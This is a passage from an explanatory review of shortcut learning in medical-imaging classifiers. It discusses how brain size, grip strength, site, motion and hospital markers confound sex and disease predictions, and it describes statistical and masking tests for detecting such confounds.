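Within the German sample, matching lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but so did choosing the same number of people at random. Ebel and colleagues infer that accuracy fell because the training sample was smaller. Matching may also have kept people who were easier to classify, as Snoek and colleagues found in their own data, and this may have hidden a small loss from removing brain size as a cue.

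The last column suggests brain size did help a little. The Human Connectome Project volunteers were not matched on size, and models trained on random samples classified them 3 to 4 points more accurately than models trained on matched samples.

However, brain size can't explain the 84.7% accuracy. After training on matched people, both models tended to score larger brains as slightly more female, in both men and women. This tendency would lower accuracy in a dataset where men have larger brains.

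Ebel and colleagues had already standardised the voxel values within each scan, which should have removed much of the information about size. But when they trained logistic regression on all participants, its "femaleness" score still correlated with intracranial volume at −0.35 among women and −0.31 among men, so standardising the images does not replace matching.

A 2022 preprint on sex classifiers without brain-size bias, by Lisa Wiersch and colleagues in Jülich, compares the two methods most directly. According to Ebel and colleagues, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 97% to 62% when Wiersch's team removed the effects of intracranial volume from the data, but was at least 92% when they matched people on it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they predicted sex from regional volumes in the Human Connectome Project, from 86% accuracy to 65% after regressing out total grey matter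 volume.

By the formula above, regression would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 92% to about 73% even if the classifier did not use brain size. That drop accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap between 92% and 62%. Matching may account for some of the rest if it kept people who were easier to classify.

The studies also used different measurements. A region's total volume is a single number, whereas a voxel map records how grey matter is distributed within the region. Ebel and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.95 in the matched sample from the cerebellum's voxels alone, compared with 0.98 for the whole brain. Hiding any one region from the models barely reduced their performance, so the information about sex is spread widely across the brain.

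These results contradict the conclusion that sex differences in grey matter are mostly a matter of size. But matching on intracranial volume doesn't remove other bodily differences. Ebel and colleagues mention cardiorespiratory fitness, which differs between the men and women in their German sample and is related to grey matter volume within each sex. Their results also concern brain structure, so they don't show that sex could be predicted equally well from functional connectivity after the same matching.

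### Grip strength

Weber and colleagues wanted to measure how much the brain contributes to muscle strength. They used brain scans and grip strength measurements from 1,045 young adults in the Human Connectome Project. They trained models on 970 people and tested them on the other 75, who were not related to one another or to anyone in the training sample.

The researchers trained separate models on five sets of features:

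- grey matter thickness, surface area and volume
- the directionality of water movement in white matter
- resting-state connectivity between 122 regions
- brain activity while people tapped the fingers of the left hand
- brain activity while people tapped the fingers of the right hand

A sixth model combined the predictions of the other five. Every model predicted grip strength better than chance, and the combined model explained 54% of the variation.

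Men's grips were much stronger than women's, with a *d* of 2.1 in the training sample. Weber and colleagues therefore subtracted each sex's average from the brain features and the strength scores. The combined model then explained only about 8% of the variation in strength. The grey matter and right-hand models did worse than guessing the average for everyone, so their values in the table below are negative.

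They then reversed the analysis and predicted sex. Accuracy was 68% to 93% with the original features and fell to 57% to 69% after they regressed out grip strength.

The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows the accuracy that the formula predicts after correction if the scans' information about sex is unrelated to strength within each sex. The formula uses *S* = 2.1 for the difference in strength.

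| Scan data | Strength: variation explained | After correction for sex | Sex: accuracy | After correction for strength | Expected if strength is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.37 | −0.04 | 84.0% | 68.0% | 66% |
| White matter | 0.34 | 0.01 | 85.3% | 69.3% | 67% |
| Resting-state connectivity | 0.45 | 0.07 | 89.3% | 57.3% | 69% |
| Left-hand task | 0.14 | 0.02 | 68.0% | 58.7% | 59% |
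| Right-hand task | 0.11 | −0.04 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 64% |
| Combined | 0.54 | 0.08 | 93.3% | 69.3% | 72% |

Sex and strength predict each other so well that the same data seem to support two different conclusions. Someone who ran only the first analysis might conclude that the scans predict strength because they reveal sex, while someone who ran only the second might conclude that they predict sex because they reveal strength. Grip strength alone predicted the sex of the 75 test participants with 94.7% accuracy, slightly better than all the scans combined. Guessing the average strength for each person's sex would have explained about 67% of the variation in strength, more than any of the brain models did.

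The models for sex and strength also relied on similar features. The correlation between their weights ranged from 0.48 for resting-state connectivity to 0.76 for white matter. This similarity doesn't show which variable the scans reflect, because any feature that differs between men and women will help to predict both. The scans may also reflect brain size, since the grey matter features included surface areas and volumes that increase with it.

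In five of the six rows, accuracy after the correction is within 3 percentage points of the value expected if strength is irrelevant, so the large drops are not evidence that the classifiers relied on strength. The results don't rule it out either, because an accuracy measured on 75 people has a standard error of more than 5 points.

Resting-state connectivity is the exception, with accuracy falling about 12 points further than expected, a little over two standard errors. It was also the single scan type that best predicted strength after the correction for sex, so it may contain some information about strength itself. But among six rows, one result this far from expected could also be due to chance.

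If the scans had predicted sex only through a linear relationship with strength, all the corrected accuracies should have been close to 50%. The combined model's 69.3% is well above that, so the scans contain some information about sex that strength doesn't account for.

Weber and colleagues suggest that researchers could separate strength from sex by scanning people before and after a strength-training programme, which changes their strength but not their sex. If a model's predictions rose with people's measured strength, the model would have to be using something other than sex.

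### Comparisons of group averages

Comparing men's and women's averages directly avoids depending on which features a classifier uses, but brain size can still confound the comparison. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* reports an apparent sex difference that followed brain size. In 138 people, a pattern in the brain's wiring differed between large and small brains among men and again among women. The difference was stronger between small-brained women and large-brained men, but the study found none between large-brained women and small-brained men, whose brains were about the same size. Each of these groups had at most 35 people, so the study could have missed a modest sex difference.

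*Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* compared 2,750 women and 2,466 men from the UK Biobank. It found differences in the structure of individual regions that were not fully explained by total brain volume, total surface area, average cortical thickness or height. It also found that functional connectivity in the default mode network was stronger in women, while connectivity in regions involved in sensation and movement was stronger in men.

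Liu and colleagues studied sex differences in brain function in 978 people performing seven tasks. They grouped the regions whose sex differences varied between tasks into four clusters. Where a cluster's activity differed significantly between the sexes, *d* was between 0.2 and 0.5, with a median of 0.3. The differences were reasonably consistent when they repeatedly split the sample in half. Maps from the two halves correlated at 0.6 for differences that depended on the task and at 0.8 for differences that appeared in every task.

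The researchers adjusted these comparisons for age and family relationships. They excluded people who moved too much but did not adjust for the remaining movement, and their model of brain activity did not include brain size or breathing. Their finding that sex differences in activity and volume occur in different places only partly makes up for these omissions. They had adjusted the volume map for total grey matter, so the comparison tests whether regional differences in volume explain the differences in activity, not whether overall brain size does.

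In a further analysis, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on activity from each task and scored how typical each person's activity was of their sex. A person's score on one task was only weakly related to their score on another. Brain size is the same during every task, so if the classifiers had mainly relied on it, people with unusually large or small brains for their sex should have had similar scores on every task. Noisy measurements would also weaken the correlations, but brain size is still unlikely to explain most of the sex differences.

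A classifier that used the task-dependent activity was 88% accurate. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the classifier's brain regions using the whole sample. This probably made little difference, since 296 of the 360 regions qualified.

Carla Sanchís Segura, first author of the 2020 study that reported the drop to 60%, describes a broader problem with such classifiers in The Transmitter's *Brain’s sex differences are subtle and contradictory, large MRI study finds*. She points out that they can put two people in the same category based on different combinations of unrelated features. This is a fair objection to treating a classifier's output as a measure of one underlying trait, but it doesn't cast doubt on the average differences.

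*Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth* estimated how strongly each point on the cortex belonged to each of 17 functional networks in children aged 9 and 10. Girls had higher values in the frontoparietal network, which helps control attention and behaviour, while boys had higher values in the default mode network. The map of sex differences correlated at 0.90 between two separate samples of about 3,200 children, and at 0.59 with the map from an earlier study by the same researchers.

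The paper reports these differences as *z*-scores, which increase with sample size. A *z*-score of 10, near the top of the mapped range, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 in a sample of 3,240, similar to the differences Liu and colleagues found in adults. A classifier that used the full maps was 87% accurate in both samples.

The researchers adjusted for age, site and head movement, and the differences remained when they also accounted for puberty and hormone levels. They did not adjust for brain size, so fitting larger brains to the standard template could still have shifted the apparent borders of boys' networks in both samples.

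In *Sex differences in functional cortical organization reflect differences in network topology*, Serio, Hettwer and colleagues (2024) conclude that sex differences in the functional organisation of the cortex reflect how its networks are arranged rather than its physical form. If they are right, anatomy is unlikely to explain most of the functional differences, although breathing and other influences on blood flow still could.

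## Tests applied to a trained classifier

Matching and regression change the data a classifier learns from. Researchers can also test a trained classifier to find out what it relies on, and most of these tests don't require retraining it. Each test detects some kinds of shortcut and misses others.

### People from other datasets

External validation exposes shortcuts that depend on one site, but many researchers still skip it. According to *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (2026), the performance of brain-scan models across independent cohorts has not been sufficiently evaluated.

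A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still perform well in external validation if the confound differs between the groups in the same direction in the new dataset and affects the scans in a similar way. This may be true of head size and breathing bursts. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues' classifiers, which used only intracranial volume, were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on a Spanish sample than on new people from the Human Connectome Project. The Stanford network's accuracy dropped more than that when it was tested on other cohorts.

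The network's success in several datasets doesn't rule out head size or breathing as confounds, although Stanford Medicine says such success "controls for many confounds." Ruling out a scanner quirk adds little, because the network trained on data from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned everyone on one machine. Differences between scanners could not have helped it separate men from women.

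Research on chest X-rays has the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance could come from confounds rather than signs of the disease, because networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* likewise acknowledges that external testing can't exclude confounding without "dedicated shortcut audits".

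Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a confound alone by measuring its accuracy on groups matched for that confound. *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain* reports a network that predicted children's sex from structural scans with 89.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was 87.3% on 2,464 boys and 2,464 girls matched on head size. A network that relied on head size alone would have been about 50% accurate on the matched children.

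The recorded stage of puberty explains little of the network's success in classifying children by sex, because its accuracy was between 88.9% and 90.1% among children at the same stage. Puberty was a possible confound because girls usually start it earlier than boys. The boys the network misclassified were further into puberty than other boys, and the misclassified girls were less far into it than other girls.

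### The partial confounder test

A correlation between a classifier's output and a confound is not suspicious in itself. Even a perfect sex classifier that ignored head size would, on average, give higher "male" scores to people with larger heads, because more of them are men. It would be more suspicious if, among men alone, those with larger heads scored higher.

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed the partial confounder test to detect this. Its null hypothesis is

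*ŷ* ⫫ *c* | *y*

where *ŷ* is the classifier's output, *c* is the confound and *y* is the true label. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". If the hypothesis is true, then once we know someone's sex, their head size gives us no further information about the score they received.

The test has four steps:

1. Record the true label, the classifier's output and the confound for each person.
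2. Estimate how the confound is distributed for each label. For a numerical confound, the test fits a smooth curve and assumes normal variation around it.
3. Make many shuffled copies of the confound by repeatedly swapping values between pairs of people. The test accepts a swap more often if it gives both people plausible values for their labels.
4. Calculate *R*², the share of variation that two variables have in common, between the output and the real confound, then between the output and each copy. The *p*-value is the share of copies whose *R*² is at least as high as the real one.

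For example, suppose brain size averages 1,600 ml in men and 1,400 ml in women, with a standard deviation of 100 ml in both. The odds of swapping two men's values are even. Swapping an average man's value with an average woman's would put each person two standard deviations from their group's average, so the odds of that swap are about 1 to 55. The shuffled copies preserve the sex difference in brain size but change which man or woman has which value. If the real values are more closely related to the classifier's output than the copies are, the output depends on brain size in a way that sex doesn't explain.

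The partial confounder test works with any classifier because all it needs from the classifier is the output. In Spisak's simulations, an ordinary partial correlation often gave false positives when the variables were slightly non-normal or nonlinearly related, whereas the partial confounder test did so only when they were extremely non-normal. No test of this kind can be both valid and useful for every possible distribution, so each must make some assumptions. The assumptions in Spisak's test are about the relationship between confound and label, which researchers can inspect more easily than a neural network's behaviour.

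The test is more likely to miss weak confounds in small samples. In simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confound responsible for about 4% of the variation in the output at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the confound had to be responsible for about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time.

### Site and motion in an autism classifier

Spisak applied the test to classifiers trained on functional connectivity data from 402 autistic people and 464 controls in the ABIDE collection. Site explained only 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis, and head motion explained 2.8%. Without correction, the classifier had an AUC of 0.71, and both site and head motion significantly biased its output.

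| Confound | Correction | AUC | *R*² between output and confound | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | None | 0.71 | 0.169 | < 0.0001 |
| Site | Regression | 0.75 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| Site | ComBat | 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| Motion | None | 0.71 | 0.111 | < 0.0001 |
| Motion | Regression | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| Motion | ComBat | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.59 |

The classifier's uncorrected output was more closely related to site than to the true diagnosis, for which *R*² was 0.126. Both corrections reduced motion bias to a level the test could not detect, but ComBat left a significant site bias.

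Correcting for site raised the AUC, which suggests that site had mostly been causing errors. Bias therefore doesn't always inflate a classifier's score, but it can still make the classifier unfit for use. Spisak warns that this classifier might label everyone scanned at Carnegie Mellon University a control.

The *p*-value of 1.0 after regression is suspiciously good. It means that the real sites were no more closely related to the output than practically any shuffled copy, although chance alone should usually have produced a stronger relationship than that. The correction probably caused this, because it subtracts each site's average, estimated from the training folds, and over all ten folds this leaves almost no average difference between sites. The regression could hardly have failed this test, so a new dataset would give a better idea of how well it worked.

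The test can also reveal confounds that researchers hadn't considered. In 999 people from the Human Connectome Project, a model that predicted fluid intelligence from connectivity was biased by scan date, giving higher predictions for people scanned later. Spisak suggests that the kind of person who volunteered may have changed as the project became better known. Anyone training a sex classifier on these data could easily check whether scan date biases it too.

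A significant result doesn't prove that the classifier uses the confound. Autism varies greatly from person to person, and if people with more pronounced traits also move more, a classifier that detected autism itself would give them higher scores. The label "autistic" doesn't record how pronounced someone's traits are, so the difference in scores would look like an effect of motion.

Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is *ŷ* ⫫ *y* | *c*. For a sex classifier and head size, this means that men and women with heads of the same size get the same scores on average. Spisak expects it to be less useful in practice, but it suits the dispute over the Stanford network. Rejecting the hypothesis would show that head size isn't the whole explanation, though breathing could still account for the rest.

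### Predicting the label from confounds alone

Another test is to train a separate model on only the confounds and compare its accuracy with the classifier's. For a sex classifier, the inputs might be brain size, framewise displacement and site. The classifier's accuracy must exceed this baseline before it counts as evidence that the scans contain information about brain function.

In Spisak's figures, site explains 1.9% of the variation and motion explains 2.8%. If the two are independent, together they would give a rough baseline AUC of 0.62, so these confounds probably don't account for all of the autism classifier's 0.71. However, a detailed record of each person's movements might predict diagnosis better than an average does.

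*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) reports baselines for five conditions visible on chest X-rays. The baseline models used only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Their AUCs ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. A network that used the image and reached 0.77 for an enlarged heart would have performed no better than the baseline.

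Some confounds are not recorded. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* addresses this with networks designed to respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate COVID-19 images from others in one public dataset, COVIDx, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. For brain scans made without a breathing belt, a network like Bayrak and colleagues' could estimate breathing from the fMRI signal, and the baseline could use that estimate as its input.

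Equal accuracy doesn't show that a classifier and a baseline use the same information, because they can be right about different people. Head size alone predicts sex with about 82% accuracy, and the Stanford network was also 82% accurate on new data, according to its critics. The table shows two extreme cases for a classifier and a head-size rule that are each 82% accurate, assuming normally distributed scores.

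| | Classifier uses only head size | Classifier's information is independent of head size |
|---|---|---|
| The two give the same answer | 100% of people | 70% |
| Both are wrong | 18% | 3% |
| Accuracy when combined | 82% | 90% |

A researcher with the predictions for each person could check which column the Stanford network is closer to. If combining the network's predictions with the head-size baseline raised accuracy to 90%, the network would have to contain information that head size doesn't provide. That information could still come from a confound that the baseline left out.

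A baseline that beats the classifier doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. In Weber and colleagues' study, grip strength predicted sex better than all the brain scans combined, but most of the corrected accuracies from the scans were about what we would expect if strength were irrelevant.

### Hiding part of the image

Masking means hiding part of the input and measuring how well the model still classifies people. If it classifies them well without the part that should matter, it must be able to use other information.

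Sourget and colleagues used 93,203 chest X-rays and trained separate networks on five versions of them: the full image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, the image without a rectangle enclosing the lungs, and that rectangle alone. Even with the rectangle hidden, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs or the rectangle hidden identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible.

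Training on masked images shows that the rest of the image contains information about the label, but not that a network trained on full images uses that information. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested the full-image networks on masked images. For all five conditions, these networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut, but cutting out the lungs leaves an unnatural edge that the networks never saw in training, and that edge alone may have worsened their performance.

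A model can also pass a masking test while relying on the wrong feature. In photographs of the back of the eye, doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, and those trained and tested without it scored 0.58 or less, so the networks seemed to rely on the right area. But disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of images, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The masking test had correctly shown where the information was, but not that the network could use size.

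Researchers can also remove one kind of information from a whole image. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduced brain scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the differences in brightness between tissues and leaves mainly shapes. At one brightness cut-off, classifiers reached an AUC of 0.69 on these images, compared with 0.72 on the originals. After skull-stripping, the figures were 0.68 and 0.73. At two lower cut-offs, accuracy was much closer to chance. Shape therefore contains nearly enough information to match the original classifier, but some of that information may come from real shrinkage caused by the disease.

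*Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers* reports a similar test on electroencephalograms, which record electrical activity through the scalp. Signals from the heart differed between men and women, but a network could still identify sex easily after the researchers removed them. This is some evidence for a real difference in brain activity that doesn't depend on blood oxygen, though head size and skull thickness could still affect what the electrodes pick up.

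Masking is harder to apply to functional connectivity than to X-rays. An X-ray has a background outside the lungs, but breathing affects the fMRI signal across the whole brain, so hiding a few regions won't remove its effect. One alternative is to train a sex classifier on signals from the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, which contain no neurons. If it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the rest of the brain, that would be a strong warning that neural activity might not be needed to classify sex.

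### What an explanation map can show

An explanation map gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the model's output. The Stanford team used integrated gradients. If *F* is the network's score, *x* the person's scan and *b* a neutral reference input, the contribution of feature *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The integral averages how steeply the score rises with feature *i* as the input changes from *b* to *x*, and the first factor is the total change in the feature.

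For example, suppose a network's score is the product of two connections, the reference is zero for both, and a person's values are 0.2 and 0.3, giving a score of 0.06. The slope for the first connection equals the current value of the second, which averages 0.15 between the reference and the person's value. The first connection therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and the second contributes the remaining 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03.

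The calculation is exact, but it describes the network's input, and a brain region's fMRI signal is the sum of neural activity (*n*) and artefacts (*a*). The network receives only this sum, so a change in *n* affects the score exactly as much as the same change in *a*. If men and women differed by the same amount in *a* instead of *n*, the scans, the network and the map would be unchanged. A better explanation method wouldn't help, because the two parts are mixed before the network receives them.

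The Stanford map's emphasis on the default mode network could reflect either a difference in neural activity or the effects of head movement on the connections measured there.

Maps of the image regions that affect a network's output are more useful when the shortcut is a visible object. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which hides patches of an image and measures how the output changes. It showed that their network used both the heart and pacemakers to identify an enlarged heart. In images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason. In eye photographs, it highlighted the optic disc, where a doctor would also look, although the network might have been using the disc's size. The researchers warn that a map of a single image may miss a pattern spread across the dataset, such as noise from a particular scanner.

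A map can still suggest what to test next. DeGrave and colleagues altered parts of the X-rays that their maps had highlighted and measured how the predictions changed. Counterfactual methods like Vigneshwaran and colleagues' take a similar approach to site effects in brain scans, and provide evidence about the model's behaviour that a map alone can't.

### Running several detectors together

Since every test has gaps, one solution is to run many of them and see whether they agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. The methods include probes, clustering and statistical comparisons between groups, and most of them examine the embeddings that a model produces from images.

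Thirteen of the methods were run on embeddings of chest X-rays to see whether they could detect the patient's sex, age and race. In the CheXpert dataset, 6 to 8 methods detected sex, depending on which of seven networks had produced the embeddings. In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, 5 or 6 methods detected it.

This agreement is weaker than it seems, because three of the 13 methods also raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other 10, only 3 to 5 detected sex in CheXpert, and 2 or 3 in MIMIC-CXR. A fourth method always raised false alarms when embeddings had 512 numbers, and at least one of the X-ray networks produced embeddings with 768. So most of the reliable methods did not detect sex, even though a simple probe could identify it almost perfectly from one network's MIMIC-CXR embeddings.

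Cajas and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the methods shows how a network stores information. The probes detected sex in most of the embeddings but never race, which could mean that the networks encode race in a more complicated way. They may be right, but the methods would also disagree if they were unreliable. Within each network, the methods that flagged age were exactly those that flagged race, which the researchers attribute to their use of yes-or-no thresholds.

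The rule for combining methods worked better on artificial data. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree produced no false alarms and detected shortcuts with an effect size of 0.5 or more, but missed those of 0.2. None of the main MIMIC-CXR results would reach that threshold.

Cajas and colleagues themselves caution that detection "does not necessarily imply causal reliance by the model", which is true of any probe. For a brain-scan classifier, the software is better for suggesting which variables to investigate than for deciding whether the model relies on them.

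### An order for testing a sex classifier

The order of the tests matters, because some are cheap and others are hard to interpret without earlier results. For a classifier trained on resting-state scans, a sensible sequence would be:

1. **Build the baseline.** Predict sex from brain size, head movement, breathing and site alone. If this is about as accurate as the classifier, accuracy can't settle anything, and the later tests become essential.
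2. **Test the unchanged classifier on other cohorts.** Calculate the AUC within each site, so that an unequal mix of men and women across sites can't inflate it.
3. **Compare individual errors.** Using the new cohorts, check whether the classifier and the baseline misclassify the same people, and whether combining them improves accuracy.
4. **Run the partial confounder test** on the new predictions, once for each recorded confound, and the full version for brain size. Probes can help to choose the variables if there are too many to test.
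5. **Hold the main suspects constant.** Score men and women with equal brain sizes, and compare scans of the same person with and without breathing bursts.
6. **Correct and retrain if a confound still matters.** Run the shuffled-feature check to make sure that the correction hasn't leaked information, then repeat the tests from step 2.
7. **Make an explanation map last.** By this stage the recorded confounds are less likely to explain the regions it highlights, which makes them better candidates for a study that measures neural activity in another way.

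## Shortcut learning in X-rays, photographs and text

X-rays, photographs and text allow experiments that are hard to run on brain scans. Researchers can choose a label that an image shouldn't reveal, vary how strongly the hospital is correlated with a disease, or erase a tumour and leave the rest of the image unchanged. These experiments give more direct evidence of how much accuracy a shortcut can produce.

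### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer, using knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These correspond to accuracies of about 59% and 67% if the groups are equal in size and the scores are normally distributed. The AUC for beer was slightly higher than the 0.71 of the uncorrected autism classifier that Spisak tested.

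*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, attributes the accuracy to confounds such as X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* adds race, gender and the city where the clinic was. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, a separate study of the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical centre with more than 95% accuracy. If people in one city drink more beer than people in another, recognising the clinic is enough to predict beer drinking better than chance.

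Some of the information may have come from the knees themselves. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger bones, so a network that estimated sex from bone size would also do better than chance at predicting who drinks beer. Bone size is a real bodily difference, like head size in brain scans, but a prediction based on it wouldn't show that beer affects the knee.

Correcting for the confounds was only marginally successful. A network could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". So if a study corrects for a confound, retrains the network and finds that accuracy barely changes, the original network may still have relied on the confound, because the retrained one may have switched to a different shortcut.

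Many people would accept an AUC of 0.73 for predicting depression from brain scans as evidence about the brain, though nobody would take the same AUC for predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays as evidence that beer changes the knee. Researchers could use implausible labels as a control by training the same network on the same brain scans to predict, for example, what people like to drink. The result would give a rough idea of how well a network can do through confounds alone, although some labels are more closely related to the confounds than others.

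### When the hospital predicts the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a network gains from recognising the hospital. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

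A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined. Within the individual sources, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. Ranking patients by their hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

On the Indiana X-rays, the network trained on pooled data had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for a network trained on Mount Sinai data alone and 0.725 for one trained on NIH data alone. It had therefore probably learned something about pneumonia as well. These figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases.

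The researchers then created five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every dataset, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. The third column below is not from the study. It shows the AUC that ranking patients by hospital alone would give on test data with the same split.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
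|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did on new patients from those hospitals. Its performance in Indiana tended to get worse as the differences grew, which suggests a strong shortcut can keep a network from learning as much about the disease. Chance could explain some of that decline, because Indiana had so few cases, but it could not explain the rise in the fourth column.

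A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

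Data from a single hospital can also have site effects. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the stored emergency X-rays had black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. A brain-imaging centre with two scanners could have the same problem if its records name the centre but not the scanner.

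### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early networks for detecting COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues recreated a typical training set, in which all the COVID-19 X-rays came from a collection of published figures and web images, and all the others came from the NIH. A network could therefore classify every X-ray correctly by recognising its source.

The researchers tested whether their networks relied on the side markers by swapping the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. On the X-ray without COVID-19, the new marker multiplied the predicted odds of the disease by about a million, an increase of 13.85 in the log odds. On the other X-ray, the swap divided the odds by almost 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended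 to appear in the COVID-19 collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

These edits show that the networks relied on the markers, but each figure comes from a single image, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually was.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This assumes that confounds explain the entire drop in performance at other hospitals, but real signs of disease could also look different on other equipment or in milder cases. To check whether milder cases explained the drop, they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

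### Treatment as a clue

A patient's treatment can also reveal their diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain through the chest wall, and the drain is easier to spot on an X-ray than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

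This shortcut may work at any hospital that uses drains, so external validation could miss it. But it fails for the patients who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that someone arriving at an emergency department with a collapsed lung won't have a drain yet.

Newer models can use similar clues. Researchers asked a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the main concepts it relied on was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) calls this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor already suspected an illness.

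Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained a simple classifier on features from MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, these figures depend on unreliable labels, because an algorithm decided which of the people without a collapsed lung had a drain. It found one in 46% of them, which seems high, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected. Such errors put people in the wrong group and could hide a larger gap.

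Brain-scan classifiers for psychiatric disorders could have a similar problem with medication. If most patients take a drug that affects blood flow or brain activity and the controls don't, a network could detect the treatment instead of the illness. It would then fail on people who haven't yet seen a doctor.

### Two networks for hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching to find out what a hip-fracture network relied on. The network had an AUC of 0.78. They tested it, without retraining it, on groups matched so that people with and without fractures were increasingly similar.

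| How the researchers chose people without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than chance. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures better than the X-rays did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-rays didn't improve the prediction.

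The researchers also showed that a network can recognise the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Cajas and colleagues misreport this as "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy". Recognising the scanner helps a network predict fractures only to the extent that fracture rates differ between scanners.

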